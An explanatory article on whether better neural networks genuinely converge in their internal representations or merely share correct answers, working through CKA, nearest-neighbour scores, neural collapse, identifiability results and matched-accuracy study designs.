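# Controlling for task performance when testing whether better models converge

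## What does it mean that better models converge, and why might shared correct answers explain it?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into long lists of numbers before it produces an answer. Researchers have compared these lists across networks since the mid-2010s, and several studies report representational convergence, meaning that networks encode the same inputs more similarly as they get better at their tasks. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the most ambitious version of this claim, that networks of different design, trained on different kinds of data, approach one shared statistical model of the world. A simpler explanation is that good models give the same correct answers. Two networks that sort inputs into the same groups at the output may well resemble each other internally for that reason alone.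 Researchers have to control for task performance to find out whether the networks share anything more.

### Comparing the insides of two networks

A *representation* is the vector of internal activations that a network assigns to an input, with one number for each neuron in a chosen layer. Researchers can't compare these vectors directly across networks, because the layers may differ in size, and even in two networks of identical design, the fortieth neuron of one has no particular relation to the fortieth neuron of the other. Instead, they calculate how similar each network's representations are for every pair of inputs, usually with the inner product (the sum of the products of matching numbers). The resulting table is the network's *similarity matrix*, which many papers call a kernel. A similarity score for two networks measures how well their tables match. Ilia Sucholutsky, an AI researcher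 at New York University, called this "measuring the similarity of similarities" in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026).

Take four photographs: a cat by day, a cat by night, a truck by day and a truck by night. The cat by day and the truck by night face left, and the other two face right. Network A represents each photograph by two numbers. The first is +1 for a cat and −1 for a truck; the second is +1 for day and −1 for night. Network B has the same first number, but its second number records direction, +1 for left and −1 for right. The truck by night is then (−1, −1) in A and (−1, 1) in B, and the two similarity matrices hold these entries:

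| Pair of photographs | Similarity in A | Similarity in B |
|---|---|---|
| Any photograph with itself | 2 | 2 |
| Cat by day, cat by night | 0 | 0 |
| Truck by day, truck by night | 0 | 0 |
| Cat by day, truck by day | 0 | −2 |
| Cat by night, truck by night | 0 | −2 |
| Cat by day, truck by night | −2 | 0 |
| Cat by night, truck by day | −2 | 0 |

A widely used score for the match is *centered kernel alignment*, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing networks. For similarity matrices $K$ and $L$ over the same inputs,

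$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L)=\frac{\langle \bar K,\bar L\rangle}{\lVert \bar K\rVert\,\lVert \bar L\rVert}.$$

The bars mark centred matrices, which are computed after subtracting the average representation from every representation. The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and each norm in the denominator is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. In the example, the representations already average to zero, so centring changes nothing. Only the four entries that pair a photograph with itself are nonzero in both tables, so the numerator is 4 × (2 × 2) = 16. Each table's squared entries add up to 32, because each pair of different photographs appears twice, so each norm is √32. CKA is therefore 16/(√32 × √32) = 0.5, half the maximum, for two networks that share one of their two features.

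Rotating a representation or multiplying all of it by a constant doesn't change CKA, so CKA doesn't depend on how the neurons are numbered. To check the measure, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten networks of the same design from different random starting weights, then matched each layer of one network to the most similar layer of another. With CKA, the best match was the layer at the same depth in 99.3% of cases, compared with 45.4% for the best of the older scores they tried.

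The *mutual nearest-neighbour score* uses less of the table. It is the share of an input's $k$ nearest neighbours that two networks have in common, averaged over all inputs. For example, if $k$ is 2 and the nearest neighbours of a beagle picture are a poodle and a wolf in one network, and a poodle and a fox in the other, the beagle scores 1/2. Unrelated networks would score about $k/(n-1)$ on $n$ inputs by chance, which is 0.01 for ten neighbours among a thousand inputs. Unlike CKA, the score does not depend on the exact distances between very different inputs. Huh and colleagues preferred it for that reason, since exactly how a model relates an orange to Bill Gates may not matter much.

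### The reported trend

The idea that good networks resemble one another is older than the Platonic hypothesis. Kornblith and colleagues (2019) found that networks trained from different starting weights became more alike as their layers got wider, with CKA approaching 1. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) describes two extreme possibilities. In the "snowflakes" scenario, successful networks differ internally in countless incompatible ways. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's line about happy families, all successful networks learn roughly the same representations.

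Bansal and colleagues tested the two scenarios by *stitching*. They joined the lower layers of one trained network to the upper layers of another through a single simple trainable layer, and measured how much accuracy the hybrid lost. The hybrid lost up to 3 percentage points when the networks differed only in their random starting weights, and up to 5 when one had learned with labels and the other without, although CKA between such pairs varied from 0.35 to 0.9. Lower layers from a network trained on more data could improve a weaker network. These results favour the Anna Karenina scenario, but stitching measures only the features that serve the task. Bansal and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it leaves out useless or random features that would lower CKA. A successful stitch therefore shows that two networks hold the answer in compatible form, but not whether they have anything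 else in common.

Huh and colleagues claimed that models become more similar as their performance rises. This is the *capability trend*. In their vision experiment, they scored 78 models on the 19 classification tasks of the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB), which measures how well a model's representations transfer to new tasks. They trained a linear classifier on each model's representations and counted a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best model's result. They sorted the models into bins by performance and computed the average mutual nearest-neighbour score within each bin, using ten neighbours and 1,000 images from Places-365, a collection of scene photographs that does not overlap with VTAB. Models in the high bins were more alike than models in the low bins, which were unlike one another.

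However, the bins differ in more than performance. Of the 78 models, 56 were convolutional networks, each trained on its own set of realistic or synthetic images, and 17 were vision transformers trained with a few well-known recipes. If the transformers are concentrated in the top bins, some of the extra similarity there may come from shared design and data.

The other main experiment compared vision models with language models. Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 Wikipedia pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models, then compared each picture's neighbours with its caption's neighbours. They measured a language model's skill in bits-per-byte, the average number of bits needed to encode a byte of text using the model's predictions; fewer bits mean better predictions. Language models with lower bits-per-byte aligned better with the vision models, in a roughly linear relation,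 and larger and better vision models aligned better with the language models.

The scores stayed low, reaching at most 0.16 out of a possible 1, so on average fewer than two of ten neighbours matched. That is far above the 0.01 expected by chance for a single comparison, but Huh and colleagues compared every pair of layers and kept the highest score, which also raises the score expected by chance. They leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of large differences. Alexei Efros of the University of California, Berkeley, argued in Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia pictures and captions carry very similar information by design, while much of what people see is hard to put into words. In later tests, researchers have disputed how much of the language-vision trend remains under better controls.

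The choice of score also matters. With CKA, Huh and colleagues saw only "a very weak trend", even among models trained on the same kind of data. When they restricted CKA to near neighbours, the trend became clearer as the neighbourhood shrank. So the agreement that grows with capability seems to be about which inputs belong close together, and correct classification would also produce this kind of agreement.

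### Why correct answers could produce the trend

A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so two models that are both right give the same answer, whatever happens inside them. Their accuracies limit how often this can happen and how rarely. If two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly and fail on the same 30, both are right on 70. If they never fail on the same question, one model or the other is wrong on 60 questions, and both are right on the remaining 40. At 95% accuracy, both are right on between 90 and 95 questions. In general, models with accuracies $p$ and $q$ are both right on at least $p+q-1$ of the questions (or none, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of $p$ and $q$.

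| Accuracy of each model | Both right, at least | Both right, if errors are independent | Both right, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| 70% | 40% | 49% | 70% |
| 90% | 80% | 81% | 90% |
| 95% | 90% | 90.25% | 95% |

*Output agreement* is the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer, right or wrong. The second column shows the minimum possible agreement at each accuracy. This minimum rises by 50 percentage points as accuracy increases from 70% to 95%, even if the models share no view of the world or training data. On its own, a finding that better models agree more therefore shows only that they are more accurate.

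Shared correct answers can also make representations similar. A classifier usually computes its answer from the last hidden layer with a linear rule, which works best when inputs of the same class are close together and separated from other classes. The similarity matrices of two accurate classifiers therefore tend to share a coarse pattern, with high values within classes and low values between them. Both CKA and the neighbour score are sensitive to this pattern.

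The cats and trucks show how strong the effect can be. If both networks improve at naming the object, the first number grows while the second stays the same. When the first number has size $a$ and the second has size 1, CKA is $a^4/(a^4+1)$, which gives 0.06 for $a=\tfrac12$, 0.5 for $a=1$ and 0.94 for $a=2$. The neighbour score with $k=1$ jumps from 0 at $a=\tfrac12$ to 1 at $a=2$. At $a=\tfrac12$, the closest photograph is the one in the same light for network A and the one facing the same way for network B, so they never coincide. At $a=2$, it is the other photograph of the same object for both. A plot of similarity against skill would look like convergence, even though A still records light, B still records direction, and the networks never share anything but the label.

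Real networks have hundreds or thousands of neurons per layer, and the label may not dominate them as it does here. Kornblith and colleagues' data offer a hint that it can come close. They compared two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, at the layer just before the output, which had 64 neurons. The networks' representations matched along approximately ten dimensions, about as many as there were classes. That number alone does not prove that these dimensions encode the classes, but we would expect it if they did.

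Huh and colleagues come close to stating the problem. One of their reasons to expect convergence is theoretical work that Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018) set out at length in *Mad Max*. Huh and colleagues summarize it as showing that models with similar outputs, for instance because both perform well, also have similar internal activations. This result supports the rival explanation equally well, since it would make the capability trend a by-product of performance.

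*Mad Max* analyses an idealised network with unlimited flexibility, trained to the optimum under a constraint on its size. The network compares each training image with one template per class. The template for the correct class is a positive multiple of the image itself, and the templates for all other classes are negative multiples. Two ideal networks trained on the same data would thus have the same templates. But a template describes the whole path from input to output, and many different sets of hidden activations could produce the same template.

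Shared correct answers fit Huh and colleagues' vision experiment better than their language-vision experiment. In the vision experiment, a sample of 1,000 images spread evenly over the 365 scene categories of Places-365 would hold fewer than three images of each. Images with the same scene label could then fill only a small part of a list of ten neighbours, although images from the same broader grouping, such as indoor or outdoor scenes, could fill much more. In the language-vision experiment, the two groups of models had no common set of answers, because one predicts text and the other processes images. Shared correct answers therefore cannot explain that result in the direct way they explain similarity between two classifiers.

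### What would count as genuine convergence

A useful test has to separate the similarity that the models' shared labels or outputs account for from the remaining similarity, called *excess similarity*. Convergence is genuine, in the sense used here, if excess similarity rises with capability. Networks A and B fail this test however large $a$ becomes, but they would pass if both came to record the light as they improved.

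If convergence persisted after controlling for task performance, that would still not establish the Platonic hypothesis. Landau and Keren (2026) point out in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that alignment between models could also mean something more modest: large training sets may simply lead different models to organise their inputs in similar, useful ways. If convergence disappeared under the control, that would not refute the hypothesis outright. Huh and colleagues hold that the demands of many tasks help drive models together, so controlling for performance may remove some of the effect under study.

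Researchers have controlled for performance in three ways. A *matched-accuracy comparison* uses models with the same score on a task, so differences in accuracy cannot explain differences in similarity. *Residualizing* uses regression to remove the part of a representation or similarity matrix that labels or outputs predict, then measures similarity in what is left. Comparisons on errors and hard examples use inputs that models get wrong, where the correct answer cannot explain why two models agree.

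## How much similarity do shared answers force on two networks?

How much similarity shared answers force on two networks depends on the measure and the layer. Networks can share answers in a weak sense, by giving inputs the same labels, or in a strong sense, by assigning the same probability to every possible answer. Shared labels alone can push CKA almost to its maximum, even when the networks have little else in common. But identical probabilities do not guarantee a high CKA or neighbour score, and they place few limits on the earlier layers.

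### Neural collapse

Labels can determine a representation almost completely, through a process called *neural collapse*. Researchers often keep training an image classifier after it labels every training image correctly, because the training loss still falls as the network becomes more confident. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied this late phase in three standard network designs on seven image datasets. At several points during training, they recorded the activations in each network's last layer before the output for the training images.

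As training went on, the representations of all images in a class shrank towards a single point, the class mean. The class means moved towards equal distances from their common centre, separated by equal angles that were as large as possible. With three classes, the means form an equilateral triangle, and with four, a regular tetrahedron. For $C$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two means approaches $-1/(C-1)$, and the means span $C-1$ dimensions.

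Two fully collapsed networks would have the same centred similarity matrix, up to a constant factor, with entries of 1 for two images of the same class and $-1/(C-1)$ for two images of different classes. Their CKA would be 1 whatever their design, and the matrix would reflect only the images' labels. Papyan and colleagues also found that accuracy on new images improved during the late phase. Collapse alone could therefore make similarity rise with capability, since networks trained for longer would be both more accurate and more alike.

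That argument is weaker for images outside the training set, and researchers normally compare networks on such images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that collapse fails on test images for ResNet18, a common image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. It also describes settings where stronger collapse on the training images goes with worse test performance. So for most comparisons, we need to know how labels affect a similarity score when collapse is only partial.

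### CKA in a partly collapsed layer

Suppose two networks sort images into ten equally common classes. In each network's last layer, half of the variance comes from differences between the class means. These means are evenly spaced, so this half is spread evenly over nine dimensions. The other half comes from details of individual images and is spread evenly over 500 dimensions. These details are uncorrelated between the two networks, so the networks share only the labels.

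CKA multiplies matching entries of the two similarity matrices, so each dimension counts by the square of its variance. A label dimension holds 0.5/9 of the variance, and the nine together contribute 9 × (0.5/9)² = 0.25/9 to the numerator. The 500 private dimensions contribute nothing to the numerator, but they add 0.25/500 to the squared norm of each matrix. The score is

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{0.25/9}{0.25/9+0.25/500}\approx 0.98.$$

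Half of each network's variance is private, but it lowers the CKA score by only 0.02. Each label dimension has about 56 times the variance of a private dimension, and CKA squares these variances, so each label dimension gets about 3,100 times the weight. CKA therefore gives more weight to variance concentrated in a few dimensions, and labels with few classes concentrate variance in this way.

The same calculation gives the following scores for other label shares, and for 1,000 classes, whose evenly spaced means fill 999 dimensions:

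| Share of variance that separates the classes | CKA with 10 classes | CKA with 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| 20% | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| 30% | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| 80% | 1.00 | 0.89 |

Raising the label share from 5% to 30% increases CKA from 0.13 to 0.91 when there are ten classes, but barely changes it when there are 1,000.

Real class means are rarely spaced so evenly. A network may place dog breeds close together and far from vehicles, which concentrates the variance in fewer dimensions. If two networks have the same uneven layout, their CKA can be well above the values in the right-hand column. A list of labels doesn't record that beagles resemble poodles, so this additional similarity doesn't follow from them and would count as excess.

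### Nearest neighbours within a class

Two networks can share the same tight classes and still have a mutual nearest-neighbour score far below 1. Suppose both networks group 1,000 images into ten tight classes of 100, and $k$ is 10. All ten neighbours of an image are then among the 99 other images in its class. If the order within each class is random, each neighbour in one network has a 10/99 chance of being among the ten neighbours in the other. The expected score is about 0.10, ten times the 0.01 expected without classes.

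The two networks from the CKA example, which score 0.98 on CKA, would get almost the same 0.10 on neighbours. If the total variance is 1, the squared distance between two images averages about 1.0 within a class and 2.1 between classes. Each image's nearest neighbours are therefore all from its own class, but their order in one network is unrelated to their order in the other.

The size of the label effect also depends on how many images of each class the researcher includes. For tight classes of $m$ images, with $m$ larger than $k$, the expected score is $k/(m-1)$:

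- With 500 images per class, the score is 0.02, hardly more than chance.
- With 11 images per class, the ten classmates fill the list exactly, and the score is 1.
- With 5 images per class, the four classmates take four of the ten places, and the score is about 0.40.

A neighbour score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the class sizes in the sample. Coarse groupings affect the score even when there are no official classes. Models that only sorted Huh and colleagues' pictures and captions into the same ten equal topics would be expected to score 0.10, and the observed maximum was 0.16. Agreement on broad topics is more than shared answers alone would produce, but much less than a shared statistical model of the world.

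### When all the probabilities are identical

A label records only the correct answer. A network also gives a probability to every other answer, and these probabilities reveal more about its last layer. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, asked how far they determine the representation. They considered networks that compute the probability of answer $y$ for input $x$ as

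$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)}.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the last hidden layer's representation of the input $x$, and $g(y)$ is a vector of weights the network has learned for the answer $y$. The formula covers ordinary classifiers as well as language models such as GPT-2, for which $x$ is a stretch of text and $y$ is the next token (a word or part of one).

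Their proof takes a few lines. Dividing the probabilities of two answers cancels the denominator, and taking the logarithm leaves $f(x)\cdot(g(y_A)-g(y_B))$. Two networks with identical probabilities must agree on this quantity for every input and every pair of answers. If the representation has $M$ dimensions, we can choose $M$ pairs whose weight differences are linearly independent, provided that the answers are diverse enough. This gives $M$ linear equations, and solving them yields

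$$f'(x)=A f(x),$$

with the same invertible matrix $A$ for every input. Identical outputs thus fix the last layer up to a linear transformation, a property called *linear identifiability*.

The diversity condition requires at least $M+1$ possible answers for an $M$-dimensional representation. Language models easily meet this requirement. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and a representation of at most a few thousand dimensions. Many image classifiers have too few classes to meet it. In Kornblith and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, the last hidden layer has 64 dimensions, but the ten classes yield only nine independent equations, so even identical probabilities would leave 55 dimensions undetermined.

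A linear transformation can also stretch a representation, and neither CKA nor the neighbour score ignores stretching. Return to the four photographs of cats and trucks by day and by night, and suppose that two networks must name both the object and the light. Network C records the object with size ½ and the light with size 1. Network D records the object with size 2 and the light with size 1, but its output weights for the object are four times smaller. The two networks give identical probabilities for every photograph. Their CKA is nevertheless

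$$\frac{\tfrac14\times 4+1}{\sqrt{\big(\tfrac1{16}+1\big)(16+1)}}\approx 0.47,$$

and their neighbour score with $k=1$ is 0. The nearest photograph in C is the one in the same light; in D it is the other photograph of the same object.

The theorem does guarantee a perfect score on measures that are unaffected by stretching. *Canonical correlation analysis*, or CCA, finds the linear combinations of neurons in one network that correlate most strongly with linear combinations in the other. The average of these correlations, the mean CCA, is 1 if one representation is an invertible linear transformation of the other, as with C and D. In the CKA example, only 9 of the two ten-class networks' 509 dimensions match, so their mean CCA would be about 0.02 if measured on enough images, even though their CKA is 0.98.

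Trained networks never produce exactly identical probabilities, but Roeder and colleagues found that their last layers still tend toward the predicted linear similarity. They trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 to predict which patch from the bottom half of an image belongs with a given patch from the top half. The pairs' representations became more linearly similar with more training, more data and more neurons per layer. They also compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that the last layers correlated much more strongly across models than three earlier layers did.

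This result gives us another way to explain why more capable models might have more similar representations, without assuming that they share a model of the world. Language models trained on similar text all approximate the same next-token probabilities, so their outputs may become more alike as they improve. If the theorem held for nearly identical outputs as well as identical ones, their last layers would then have to become closer to linearly related.

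### When the probabilities are only close

However, this often doesn't hold when the two networks' outputs are only approximately equal. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that two networks can have an arbitrarily small *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL, and still have last layers that no linear transformation brings close together. For each input, KL averages the difference between the two networks' log-probabilities, weighted by the first network's probabilities. It is zero when the outputs are identical, and training a network with the usual loss amounts to reducing the KL between the data and the network.

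This is because KL gives almost no weight to unlikely answers. Suppose one network gives a photograph of a cat the probabilities 0.99 for "cat", 0.009 for "dog" and 0.001 for "truck", while another network swaps the last two. The KL is 0.008 × ln 9, or about 0.018. If both networks become more confident, with probabilities of 0.999, 0.0009 and 0.0001, still with the last two swapped, the KL falls to about 0.0018. But "dog" is still nine times as likely as "truck" in one network, and the reverse is true in the other. The geometry of the last layer depends on the logarithms of such ratios, as the derivation above shows, and these haven't changed.

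In the proof, the answers have weight vectors of equal length but different directions, and each input's representation is closest in direction to the vector for its most likely answer. The second network assigns the same vectors to different answers, so classes that are neighbours in the first network end up far apart in the second. Lengthening the weight vectors makes both networks more confident without moving the representations. In a simulation, increasing the length from 3 to 18 reduced the KL from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean CCA stayed at about 0.001 or below. So two classifiers can both come arbitrarily close to a perfect training loss and still arrange their classes in unrelated ways.

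Nielsen and colleagues saw a similar rearrangement in ResNet18 networks that they trained normally on CIFAR-10, with a two-dimensional last layer so that they could plot it. Images with the same label formed clusters, and trucks were consistently next to automobiles, but their other neighbor was ships in one network and horses in another. These two networks had almost equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean CCA of 0.55. Their KL was about 1.1, which isn't small, so the pair illustrates the rearrangement but doesn't confirm the theorem. An ordinary network also has much more room to arrange ten classes than two dimensions allow.

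A different measure of closeness, the *log-likelihood variance distance*, does provide a guarantee. It compares the two networks' log-probabilities after rescaling them to a common spread, and takes the largest mismatch across answers and a set of inputs. It doesn't weight the log-probabilities by probability, so unlikely answers count as much as likely ones. If this distance is at most $\epsilon$ and the representation has $M$ dimensions, the dissimilarity of suitably transformed last layers is at most $2M\epsilon$, on a scale where 0 means a perfect match.

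The guarantee is informative only if $\epsilon$ is below $1/(2M)$, which is 0.25 for two dimensions but 0.00065 for the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2. The CIFAR-10 pair had a distance of about 1.55. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks had smaller distances between them and more similar representations, even though Nielsen and colleagues kept only networks with more than 90% accuracy. Accuracy could still vary above that threshold, but the result suggests that capacity affects similarity separately from accuracy.

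### Copying a teacher's answers

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, developed a simpler distance and tested it by training networks to copy other networks. The *logits* are the scores $f(x)\cdot g(y)$ before the network turns them into probabilities. The logit distance $d$ is the root mean squared difference between two networks' logits, each centred to average zero over the answers. For representations with $m$ dimensions,

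$$\text{mean CCA}\;\ge\;1-\frac{d^2}{m\,\mu_m},$$

where $\mu_m$ is the variance of the first network's logits in the least variable of the $m$ directions that they span. A small logit distance therefore guarantees similar last layers, unless some direction hardly affects the logits.

KL can also limit the logit distance, but only if every answer has a probability of at least $\tau$, and the limit is weak. The squared logit distance may be as large as $4(\ln\tau)^2/\tau$ times the KL. With 100 classes, $\tau$ can't exceed 0.01, so this factor is at least about 8,500. It is that small only when a network assigns every class the same probability, and it is far larger for a confident network.

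In the experiments, a student network learned to imitate a teacher network by minimising either the KL divergence or the squared logit distance. There were three datasets: an artificial one with seven classes, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and SUB (synthetic bird images in 33 classes). All three meet the requirement of more answers than dimensions.

| Dataset | Teacher's accuracy | KL student: accuracy | KL student: mean CCA with teacher | Logit student: accuracy | Logit student: mean CCA with teacher |
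|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| SUB | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

On the artificial data, both kinds of student matched the teacher's near-perfect accuracy, but only the logit students matched its representation. Shared correct answers therefore didn't force similarity there, at least as measured by CCA. In the bird data, each image was annotated with an attribute, such as the colour of the bird's crest, which the teacher had learned to represent. A linear classifier could read this attribute with 92% accuracy from the teacher's last layer, 72% from the logit students' and only 6% from the KL students', compared with 3% for guessing. Yet the KL students named the bird slightly more accurately than the teacher did.

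The representations in these experiments had only 2, 50 and 10 dimensions, and CCA gives a low-variance dimension the same weight as a high-variance one. CKA could therefore be much higher than the low CCA values. Nielsen and colleagues also note that other researchers have found linear similarity between networks trained with the usual loss. They suggest that something besides close outputs, such as what happens early in training, may cause this similarity.

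### Earlier layers

All these guarantees concern the last hidden layer. An earlier layer can change without affecting the output if the next layer compensates. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out exactly how much freedom this allows in networks with one hidden layer and no nonlinear steps. The first weight matrix $W_1$ turns an input $x$ into hidden activations $W_1x$, and the second, $W_2$, turns these into the output $W_2W_1x$. Replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $Q$, changes the hidden activations but not the output. The hidden layer can also carry input information that the task doesn't need, as long as $W_2$ cancels its effect.

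This freedom allows almost any similarity matrix. Braun and colleagues found a network that solved its task perfectly while its hidden representations of the items formed the outline of an elephant. When they let networks drift randomly among perfect solutions, the correlation between two networks' similarity matrices fluctuated unpredictably, even when both computed the same function. They also used linear regression to predict one network's hidden layer from another's. How well this worked depended mainly on the kind of solution each network had, and only slightly on whether they computed the same function.

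The freedom disappears if the network must also minimize the combined size of its hidden activations and output weights. All perfect solutions that do so have the same similarity matrix, which the training data determine completely. If the inputs are linearly independent and each has one of several equally common labels, the formula for this matrix in *Not all solutions are created equal* reduces to a multiple of the *label similarity matrix*, which records only whether two inputs have the same label. Two such networks would therefore reach a CKA of 1 in the hidden layer because of the labels alone, much like two collapsed classifiers in the last layer.

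Braun and colleagues found that robustness to noise in the weights requires such a solution, while low error on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs don't. Training methods that keep weights small could also lead networks to it, so the similarity of real networks may come from shared answers together with a common bias toward economical solutions.

The main conclusions extend in part to nonlinear networks. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons on handwritten digits from MNIST, starting from small weights. Its similarity matrix showed the digit classes clearly. They then altered the hidden activations for 1,024 training images until the activations together looked like a picture of two elephants, without changing the network's predicted label for any image in the training set. Networks can therefore give the same answers with very different hidden activations.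 This doesn't show that ordinary training produces such differences, and the unaltered network had learned class structure.

### What each measure and layer can reveal

The same networks can look nearly identical or almost unrelated, depending on the measure:

| Measure | Two networks that share only ten labels, with half their variance private | Guaranteed to be 1 in the last layer if all probabilities are identical? |
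|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.98 | No; 0.47 for networks C and D |
| Mutual nearest-neighbour score | 0.10, with 100 images per class and ten neighbours | No; 0 for networks C and D |
| Mean CCA | 0.02 | Yes, if the answers are diverse enough |

A high CKA between classifiers with few classes is weak evidence that they share anything beyond the labels. A nearest-neighbour score well above the value expected for the class sizes is better evidence, because the networks must also agree on which members of a class, or which related classes, belong close together. A few shared labels do little to raise mean CCA, but for language models it can reflect that they predict the same text.

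The effect of shared answers depends just as much on the layer. Labels have their strongest effect in the last hidden layer on training images, where collapse occurs, and a weaker one there on new images. Nielsen and colleagues describe extending the identifiability results to earlier layers as an open problem, and the linear networks show that the answers alone can leave such a layer almost unconstrained. High similarity in an early layer is therefore harder to attribute to shared answers, although economical training can make the labels affect earlier layers too. If a score keeps only the best-matching pair of layers, as Huh and colleagues' language-vision score does, readers can't tell whether the similarity is in early or late layers unless the researchers also report which layers matched.

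## Are models of equal accuracy still alike?

Better models might be more alike because they share more correct answers. One way to control for this is to compare models that are equally accurate. Such comparisons show that equally accurate models can differ a great deal internally, depending on how they learned and which images the researcher uses. But they don't settle whether better models converge, because two equally accurate strong models still give the same answer more often than two equally accurate weak models.

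### Four matched-accuracy designs

The simplest design is to score a set of trained models on one task, keep the pairs whose scores differ by less than, say, one percentage point, and measure how similar the two models in each pair are. This can show whether equally accurate models are more alike when they share an architecture.

In their vision experiment, Huh and colleagues apply the same idea at several levels of performance. They sort models into bins by performance and check whether average similarity within a bin rises from the weakest bin to the strongest.

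A third design separates the effect of a model's size from that of its performance. The researcher trains a small model to the end and records its loss on new data. They train a larger model, save copies along the way, and keep the copy that first reaches the small model's loss. Repeating this with different random starting weights gives a group of small models and a group of large models, all with the same loss. If two large models are still more alike than two small ones, lower loss can't be the reason.

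However, the large models in this design have not finished training, so they may lack structure that forms late. Models with equal loss can also make different predictions. A language model that always gives the correct next token a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit per token. So does a model that gives the correct token a probability of 1 half the time and 1/4 the other half.

The fourth design keeps all pairs and adjusts for accuracy by regression. For models $i$ and $j$ with accuracies $p_i$ and $p_j$, the researcher might fit

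$$s_{ij}=\beta_0+\beta_1 c_{ij}+\beta_2\,\frac{p_i+p_j}{2}+\beta_3\,|p_i-p_j|+\varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the pair's similarity, $c_{ij}$ is another indicator of capability, such as the average size of the two models, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the part that the regression leaves unexplained. A positive $\beta_1$ means that larger models are more alike than smaller models of the same accuracy.

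The pairs in the regression aren't independent, because each of the 64 models appears in 63 of the 2,016 pairs. The researcher should therefore estimate the uncertainty by resampling models rather than pairs. The effect of shared labels on CKA is also strongly nonlinear. In the earlier ten-class example, CKA rose steeply and then levelled off near 1 as the labels' share of the variance grew. A linear adjustment would leave some of this effect behind, and the remainder could look like convergence.

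### Why equal accuracy is not enough

If two networks sort images into ten classes and make their errors independently and at random, they agree on 50% of the images when both are 70% accurate, and on 81% when both are 90% accurate. The accuracy gap is zero in both cases, but agreement is 31 percentage points higher in the second.

Matching would not have revealed the problem with networks A and B in the cat and truck example either. Both encode the object equally strongly at every stage, so a researcher would always count them as matched, even as the growing object signal raises their CKA.

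Huh and colleagues' bins have the same weakness. Models in the same bin perform about equally well, but those in the top bin have more correct answers in common than those in a low bin. Binning keeps a performance gap between two models from lowering the pair's similarity, but high performance can still raise it. It is uncertain how much of the trend this explains, because Huh and colleagues measured similarity on scene photographs that were not part of the performance tests.

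Besides matching accuracy, researchers therefore need to compare weak and strong pairs with the same output agreement. In the regression, they can do this by adding output agreement as a control. If $c_{ij}$ is the pair's average accuracy and the separate accuracy terms are dropped, $\beta_1$ then measures whether more accurate models are more alike at the same level of agreement.

Matching agreement creates a selection problem, though. Two models with 70% accuracy can agree on 81% of the images only if at least two-thirds of their errors fall on the same images, and they must then give mostly the same wrong answers. Weak models that agree this often are probably closely related, for example by having the same design and training data. They may be unusually similar internally for that reason, which would hide real convergence among the stronger models.

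A researcher could instead keep typical pairs of models and choose the images so that each pair agrees on the same share of them. But the images that two weak models agree on are likely to be easier than those that two strong models agree on. Output agreement also doesn't measure confidence. Two pairs can agree equally often even though one separates the classes much more widely in its representations, which raises CKA.

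### The same answers without the same features

An older experiment happens to match output agreement almost perfectly. In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) trained two groups of five networks on CIFAR-10. The first group learned the true labels. The second learned randomly shuffled labels, the same for all five networks, and had to memorise the images one by one because the labels had nothing to do with what the images showed. All ten networks reached a training loss near zero, so the networks within each group gave nearly identical answers on the training images.

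Morcos and colleagues compared the networks layer by layer on those training images, using *projection-weighted CCA*, a version of CCA that gives more weight to the directions that account for more of a layer's activity. The early layers were equally similar in both groups, perhaps because any image classifier needs detectors for edges and other simple features. In later layers, the networks trained on true labels were much more alike than those trained on shuffled labels, though still far from identical.

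Shared answers can't explain this difference, because the networks within each group agreed on almost every answer. Two memorising networks were also no more alike than a memorising network and one trained on true labels. With ten equally common classes, the shuffled labels match the true ones on only about 10% of the images. So raising output agreement from about 10% to almost 100% made no clear difference to how similar the hidden layers were. This fits what Braun and colleagues found in linear networks, where identical outputs left the hidden layer almost unconstrained.

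Part of the result may come from the similarity measure, projection-weighted CCA. For the earlier pair of networks that share only ten labels, it would be about 0.12 if each neuron mixes all the dimensions at random. It is therefore fairly insensitive to shared labels, like mean CCA and unlike CKA.

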